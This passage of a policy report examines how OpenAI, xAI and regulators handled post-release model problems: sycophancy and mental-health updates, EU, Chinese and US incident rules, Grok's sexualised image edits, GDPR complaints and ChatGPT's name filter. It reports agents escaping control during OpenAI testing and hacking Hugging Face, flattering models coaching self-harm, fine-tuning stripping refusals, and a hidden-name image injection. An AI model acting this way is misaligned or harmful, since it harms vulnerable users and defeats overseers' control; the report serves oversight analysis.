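The rollback did not settle how ChatGPT should respond to people seeking deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI acknowledged had become much more common than a year earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, which promised to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls.

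By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the new routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation turned emotional. Unlike the fallback model for Fable 5, the replacement was a model OpenAI considered better suited to such messages. ChatGPT told users which model was answering only if they asked. Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, some of whose messages now went to a different model.

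On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model in August. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process. Staff listed the ways a conversation could do harm and wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, describing the signs of each danger and what good and bad answers look like. Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers for the training, rated answers from different models and advised on the general approach. OpenAI then trained the model, measured the results and revised the parts that still failed.

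OpenAI also made the Model Spec more explicit that the model should support a user's relationships with other people, avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality and may be linked to distress, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It then offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a doctor. This response avoids both sycophantic agreement and a blunt refusal to discuss the belief, which could leave the user alone with the fear.

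OpenAI combined the training with product changes that gave users easier access to crisis hotlines and had ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions.

### How much the update improved

OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of each problem and measured the model's answers in three ways. It measured the drop in undesired answers on live traffic and scored answers with automated tests, in both cases comparing the October version with GPT-5 as it was on 15 August. Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o.

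| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected each week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages affected | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers, automated test | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

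These small shares of users amount to large numbers of people. Bentley (2026), a paper on testing chatbots for suicide risk, puts the number of users with suicidal plans or intent at roughly 1.2 million a week. That implies a total of about 800 million weekly users. At that total, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 people. Some people appear in more than one group.

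OpenAI warned that these estimates could change a lot. If 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will report about 1,090, nearly eleven times the true number. Detection errors could therefore also distort the live-traffic results. OpenAI also published only the relative fall in bad answers, not the rates before and after. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% of answers in these conversations bad if the earlier rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

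The automated tests show the largest gains, but these may overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were partly due to chance, so a new model will usually score better on the same cases even if it is no better overall. OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to judge it, so a high score means that the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good answer. None of the three measures tracked whether users were better off.

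The clinicians' ratings are harder to dismiss, since people with relevant training read more than 1,800 answers. Their smaller percentages don't contradict the automated scores, because GPT-4o may have started from a different level than the August version of GPT-5. But pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Part of that agreement would arise by chance, which statisticians correct for with a measure called kappa:

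κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician rejected half the answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would lie between 0.42 and 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If each rejected only a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI called the agreement "fair" and did not give the share of answers that clinicians rejected. Because the clinicians disagreed this much, their ratings are better evidence of a general improvement than of an exact percentage, and no amount of training could satisfy every clinician.

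The update had mostly good side effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on the company's older safety tests. The share of acceptable answers to requests for instructions on self-harm rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, and the scores for threats, sexual exploitation and resistance to known jailbreaks also improved. The score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

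Factual accuracy also got slightly worse. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and false ones rose from 49% to 52%. That is roughly 120 more false answers, which is probably too many to be due to chance. Catastrophic forgetting is one possible cause, but OpenAI did not explain the drop. A better response matters far more to a person in crisis than a slightly lower score on trivia, but the default model also answers everyone else's questions, and more than 99% of users showed none of the signs that the update addressed.

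Long conversations were a known weakness because a model's safeguards can become less reliable as messages accumulate. OpenAI selected realistic long conversations in which a model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models answered reliably in them over 95% of the time. It later added "safety summaries", limited to self-harm and harm to others, to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. Its testers found that the summaries made little difference in ordinary chats and that users had no meaningful preference for answers with or without them.

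### Retiring GPT-4o

The older GPT-4o stayed available to paying users throughout these changes, apart from a brief removal in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

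These objections made the safety problem harder. Users valued GPT-4o partly for its warmth, but too much warmth had forced the April rollback. The clinicians found fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in all three areas, so keeping GPT-4o meant keeping a model that handled distress less well. Users who had become emotionally dependent on it were among the least likely to switch by choice. The message-by-message routing reduced this risk but gave GPT-4o's users another reason to complain.

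OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though on a service as large as ChatGPT that is a lot of people. The share also probably understates the demand, since it seems to include people on the free service, who could not choose the model.

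OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. Its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, told developers that they could still use the model through the API. Other companies' products could therefore continue to run it without ChatGPT's routing and parental controls.

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations the year before. Some of the conversations involved models other than GPT-4o. Families and others had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Such reports do not establish that the conversations caused the deaths, and OpenAI disputes the families' claims. But they suggest that returning to the previous version in April 2025 did not settle whether GPT-4o was safe for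 vulnerable people.

### Outside tests and self-measured results

By then there was some independent evidence of improvement. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that later joined OpenAI's pilot scheme for outside assessors, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results concern later models, so they support the general direction of OpenAI's work more than they support the percentages it published for October 2025. OpenAI itself later reported that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

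In 2026, OpenAI made its testing easier to examine by publishing MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 invented conversations that range from everyday worries to emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* explains that two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance, so a model can gain points for good advice and lose them for harmful advice.

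Diario TI objects that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol to mark the answers and published the scores, so the results are not an independent clinical validation. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, and OpenAI's models have more in common with Sol than a competitor's do. The test set is public, so other researchers can repeat the test with a different marker. OpenAI reported that models still had trouble asking for the right background and judging how urgent a situation was. It has kept testing for these problems. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report for an October update, includes MentalHealthBench, tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, and separate tests for users under 18.

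OpenAI has offered a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers since August 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, and stronger protections against the chatbot expressing personal feelings for the user. The teen version also notifies parents if it detects acute distress. OpenAI applies the protections to anyone its software estimates to be under 18, regardless of the birth date on the account.

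In October, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, published a test of more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on new accounts linked to parents, and the parents received no alerts. Some results were worse than before the teen version launched. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that ChatGPT referred users to crisis hotlines less often and that testers easily got round the study mode. If those comparisons are sound, an update meant to protect teenagers weakened one of the most important protections.

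OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media stood by its findings and said it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features had fully launched. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who link a new account may unknowingly be without working alerts for a while.

Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI announced further protections on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when the user shows no violent intent. For users of any age, it may end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence. After several such conversations, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, and it plans to tell the parents if the account belongs to a teenager.

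ChatGPT will also limit what it tells anyone about past armed attacks, especially mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. That will hinder some journalists, historians and crime researchers. OpenAI planned to introduce the measures over the following weeks and keep refining them.

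## Legal duties after release, and the Grok image restrictions of January 2026

OpenAI decided for itself when to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o and how ChatGPT should answer people in distress. Laws in the European Union, China, California and New York now limit that freedom by requiring the companies behind large models to keep assessing risks after release, to report serious incidents or, in China, to correct a model that has produced illegal content. Regulators can also act under older laws on consumer protection or online platforms, as several did in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent.

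### What the EU requires after release

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Systemic risks are those that come with the most capable models and could affect public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the threshold.

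Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft. They must also report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" to the authorities without undue delay. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until a year later, according to its *General FAQ*. Since then it has also been able to require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The United States has no federal law of this kind, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls against Claude Fable 5.

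Article 55 is short, and most of the detail comes from a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A provider can follow the code or show that it complies with the article in some other adequate way. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires signatories to write a Model Report for each model, explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They submit the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

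Signatories must update the report when they have reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code gives several examples:

- Further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or in different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
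- New research suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

If the provider causes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. When the cause is external, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this.

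The provider must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can extend this to 15 business days if it believes the provider is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. For its most capable models, a provider must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The provider can skip this update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

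These rules rely heavily on the provider's own tests. OpenAI's evaluations did not clearly show that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was more dangerous than the one before. A company with such results could conclude in good faith that nothing material had changed, release the update and learn of the problem from its users. The code does require lighter tests at set points and continued monitoring after release, which might reveal such problems sooner.

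### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and they start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
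| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report harm even without proof that its model caused it, as long as it suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood". The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and what the provider has done or intends to do about it. If the problem continues, the provider must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the problem's resolution. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Samwald and colleagues added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

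None of these deadlines applies to the fix. A provider could send its first report on the fifth day, say that a fix is planned, and keep sending updates for months while it worked on it. Article 55 separately requires the provider to reduce systemic risks but sets no deadline for doing so.

*EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting an incident, which gives providers some leeway. A provider that disputes a link between its chatbot and a death, as OpenAI does, could argue that it never had a reasonable suspicion and so the ten days never began. The AI Office could disagree, but it would first have to learn of the death from someone else.

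### When a changed model counts as a new one

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether an updated version of a model is legally a new product depends on who made the change. A model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run and includes anything the original provider does to it afterwards. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this includes fine-tuning after release and that the provider's own update never creates a new model, however much computing it uses.

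The provider therefore doesn't have to redo all its paperwork with each update. Its duties continue when it gives the model a new version number, and it has to keep the documentation current for as long as the model is on the market.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. If an updated model still counts as the same model, an old model with new post-training would seem to keep the 2027 deadline, however much its behaviour had changed. The Commission may not accept this literal reading in an extreme case.

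Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computing:

C_modification > C_original ÷ 3

For Grok 4, a third of the original training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run cost $490 million, so that much training would cost about $163 million. If the modifying company cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

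Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. The lower threshold is more than 500,000 times as high. The European Commission intended this so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that exceeds the relevant threshold has to document only its own modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties of Article 55.

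However, the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A short fine-tuning run can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests, yet under this test whoever ran it would not become a new provider. The Commission assumes that the original provider could not have foreseen how a modification using more than a third of the original training compute would affect risk. In effect, it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is reasonable for a company that controls fine-tuning through its own service and can refuse a job. It is much harder for one that has published its weights, because it cannot see who is modifying them.

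The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines but still look at each case individually.

### China's duty to correct the model

China's rules are more specific than the EU's about how a provider must fix a model. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. The provider must then correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 would have given providers three months to prevent a repeat through training, but the final version sets no fixed period.

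The duty thus covers both a quick block and a change to the model's behaviour. A national security standard that took effect in November 2025 also covers maintaining keyword lists and test questions. A keyword list is quick to extend, but new wording can easily get around it, as with the pattern matching that Peng and colleagues tested. Further training may cover more wordings but risks side effects elsewhere.

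Illegal content in China includes anything the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. The procedure that makes a company repair a dangerous model can therefore also make it train the model to avoid political subjects. Whether a repair under these rules makes the model safer depends on the content that prompted the repair.

### Incidents under California and New York law

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was the country's first law regulating developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties.

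Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

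California also requires a developer to publish a report on its safety assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. California has no numerical test for substantial modification like the EU's one-third guideline. The phrase can cover the developer's own updates, so the same round of post-training could count as a substantial modification under California law but leave the model legally unchanged under EU law.

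The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first large test of SB 53, but the law did not apply. California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophe, and the break-in at a software company involved none of these. The EU code lists serious cyberattacks as a separate category and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. It also covers incidents during development, although Latham & Watkins' objection about open criteria would apply here too.

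In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published its own disclosure framework and promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it was unsure they mattered. The framework could reveal more incidents than SB 53 does, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

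### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit relies on older and broader laws than SB 53. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute could in principle support the claim. But the state does not need to show that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident.

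Its first claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. The complaint alleges that the company removes safeguards from experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim is that unsafe testing created a danger to the public that outweighs the testing's social value. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

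The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court might count many more violations, for instance if it looked at how often the company had misled consumers. The order the state wants matters more. According to Reuters, it would require OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, so a judge could end up deciding which safeguards are good enough.

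The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls on agents and better isolating its test environments. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The attack came from models in testing, but consumer law also applies to released models. In October, eight states sued OpenAI in several courts, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Such suits can address harms that no legislator foresaw, but they are slow and give developers little advance guidance on what they must fix. Claims based on misleading statements also create more legal risk for a company that publishes detailed promises about its safeguards than for one that publishes nothing. SB 53 reduces that incentive to stay silent by requiring large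 developers to publish their safety frameworks.

### The restrictions on Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which belonged to xAI, began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real people. They posted a request under someone's picture, typically to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok replied in public with the edited image. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. X restricted the feature in two steps:

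| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could create or edit images by asking Grok on X | Requests from subscribers; requests from anyone through Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for any user; X also blocked such images by location where they are illegal | Requests through the separate app and website, where testers still obtained sexualised images |

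The first restriction was a product rule that limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still make the same images as before. X argued that payment made abusers easier to identify. That may have deterred some of them, but the British government objected that X had turned an unlawful service into a premium one.

The second restriction targeted the content. Consent separates abuse from ordinary photo editing, but software cannot detect consent from a picture. A woman trying out swimwear on her own photograph and a stranger humiliating her may send the same image with the same words. X therefore refused such edits for everyone, which also blocked harmless ones. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 follows the same reasoning, which is easier to defend in X's case because the harmless requests have little value compared with the harm to victims.

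Blocking by location was weaker because users can disguise their location with a virtual private network. It also protects people according to where the abuser lives, so someone in a country with a strict law could still find altered pictures of herself made in a country without one.

The larger gap was that the restrictions covered Grok on X but left other routes to the same image generator open. When a developer fixes a product built around a model, it has to repeat the fix in every other product that uses the model. Changing the image generator's weights, or placing one filter directly in front of it, would have covered them all at once. Both changes take longer to test, though a filter would not have taken much longer.

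### What the regulators did

Regulators used whatever powers they had:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access within about a month, after receiving assurances about safeguards.
- Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act.
- California opened an investigation in the same week. On 16 January the attorney general ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of the images immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He cited the criminal law on sexual images of children as well as civil law.
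- The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

The Commission's choice of law reflects the timing. The AI Act's duties for large models already applied, and xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the code, but the Commission could not yet issue fines under those rules. The AI Office had also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that fell short of the code as acting in good faith. xAI might also have argued that a version of Grok built on a model from before August 2025 had until 2027 to comply.

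It is also unclear how well the rules for systemic risk fit this case. Samwald and colleagues wrote their chapter for models, not the products around them, although providers are supposed to take those products into account. The images could count as serious harm to mental health or a breach of fundamental rights, in which case xAI would have 15 days to report them. But the main fault was that a product let strangers edit one another's photographs in public, which a platform law covers more directly.

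An amendment to the AI Act has since closed part of this gap. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. Breaches of the Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for breaches of the duties on providers of large models is €15 million or 3%. The ban applies regardless of model size, so it can cover small "nudify" apps whose models fall far below 10^25 operations.

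### Whether deadlines favour quick filters

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the EU code's safety chapter a large advance on current industry practice, and expects it to improve safety if enough companies adopt it. One reason is that the code requires a full risk assessment before a significant update. Without that requirement, a company under commercial pressure can release the update first and look for problems afterwards. Reporting deadlines also make it harder for a provider to ignore a known fault, because it has to tell the AI Office how it is dealing with the problem.

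The Grok case supports this only in part. X imposed its second restriction five days after the first, while two countries were blocking the service and others were opening investigations. That is much faster than a company would usually retrain a model, which suggests that the threat of losing a market speeds up repairs. But X also faced public anger, so it is unclear how much of the speed was due to regulators. The code's reporting deadline is very unlikely to have been the reason, since it allows 15 days and both restrictions came within six days of each other.

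The opposing view is that this kind of pressure rewards whatever a company can announce soonest. X's first measure, a paywall, fits that description. The EU code may add to the problem. It lists further post-training as an example of a change that can require a full assessment before release. A filter that only blocks more requests would usually not need one, because it is unlikely to weaken the case that the model is safe. A provider choosing between the two therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to add the filter and leave the model's behaviour as it is.

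The code acknowledges that a safeguard that reduces one danger while preserving useful abilities, such as legitimate biomedical research, takes more technical effort than a less selective one. It encourages signatories to develop such safeguards, but sets no deadline and offers no reward beyond recognition.

A quick filter is still often the right first step, as with the crude biology filter that Anthropic later replaced on Fable 5. But a provider may never replace its filter, because press coverage has stopped and the remaining harm falls on users whose harmless requests are refused. Under the code, a regulator can press for a replacement at two points, the six-monthly Model Report and the root-cause analysis in the final incident report. The incident report is the weaker opportunity because its 60-day period starts only when the incident is resolved, and a provider may consider it resolved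 as soon as the filter is in place.

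## Requests to erase personal data from ChatGPT

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an individual can demand that a provider fix a problem, whereas the AI Act relies on regulators to do this. Since 2023, people have used the GDPR to challenge false statements ChatGPT made about them.

### Rights written for records

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 15 lets people ask which data a company holds about them and where it came from. Article 16 lets them have errors corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in some circumstances. A company can refuse a request if it has a lawful reason, such as freedom of expression.

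These rights are easy to apply to a customer database, where a clerk can correct a wrong birth date by overwriting one field and then check the result. They are harder to apply to a language model, because a fact about a person has no single known place in the weights, and the same weights also serve other purposes.

A false statement about a person may have no source in the training data. The model writes whatever continuation its weights make likely, so if it learned little about someone, it may fill the gap with details typical of stories about other people. Deleting every training document that mentions the person would not remove such an error.

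### The complaints by noyb

Both problems appear in complaints by noyb, a nonprofit in Vienna that enforces privacy law. The first, filed with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, concerned an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date for the complainant's birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way of doing so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. OpenAI also did not disclose what data it had processed about him or where the data came from. The group asked the data protection authority to investigate, enforce his request for access to his data and impose a fine.

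The second complaint involved a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge. But noyb (2025) noted in its complaint to the Norwegian authority that the answer gave his home town and number of sons correctly, and that the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one.

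Those details made the story more believable to anyone who knew him. They are weaker evidence that the model had learned about his family. The name is recognisably Norwegian and about 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim, so the model could have guessed the town by luck. It is less likely to have guessed several details correctly, but the complaint does not show where they came from.

Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a standard reply. OpenAI had meanwhile released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to recur. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). It's unclear whether the update changed anything about Holmen in the model's weights, since a web search can improve an answer without changing the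 weights.

The complaint asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. OpenAI's terms warn that answers may be inaccurate, which noyb read as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy rule. That reading is too strong, because the law requires reasonable steps rather than perfection. However, a general warning does not correct a specific error that someone has reported.

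It is unclear how far either complaint has progressed. One cause of delay is the question of which country's authority should decide. The GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argued that this office had few staff, most of them in sales and customer support, and no real power over the model, and that Norway could therefore act alone. TechCrunch (2025) noted that Poland's authority had been investigating another complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 without reaching a decision.

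Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT's processing of personal data in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling people too little about it. OpenAI said it would appeal. The fine therefore did not settle what a company must do about a false statement in an answer.

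### The name filter

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It started an answer, then deleted the text and showed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a fixed filter on the model's output and listed five other blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

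The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. The filter also blocked the names of Turley, a law professor who had written that month about a sexual harassment scandal ChatGPT had invented about him, and Scorza, a board member of the Italian authority that had just restricted ChatGPT. The pattern was not consistent, because ChatGPT still responded to the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

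OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It later removed the Mayer block, which it called a mistake by one of its tools. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

Two observations show that the filter had not changed the model's weights. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through the API. 404 Media found that the chat also broke off when a user asked the model to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name, so the model must have generated the name itself, and the filter then stopped it.

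The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating a false accusation under the person's name, but it also blocked every true statement that used the name. It could not block a description that omitted the name, such as one giving only the mayor's town and office, and the weights still contained whatever the model had learned.

Blocking a name also affected people who had made no request. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people may be called David Mayer. If 500 people share a blocked name, protecting one of them also blocks answers about the other 499. A teacher with a David Mayer in class could not use ChatGPT to sort the class register.

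Attackers could use the filter too. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of a math problem. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user might never have learned why. A website owner could also add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it. This is a form of prompt injection that works by triggering the safeguard, so the model doesn't need to obey the hidden text.

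Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Staff weigh factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and the public interest in it. The page contains no commitment about the model's weights or training data.

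Applicants must supply proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the relevant chats. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence it receives and does not investigate disputed facts itself. This process is easier for someone with a court decision in their favour than for someone like Holmen, who would have to prove that a crime never happened.

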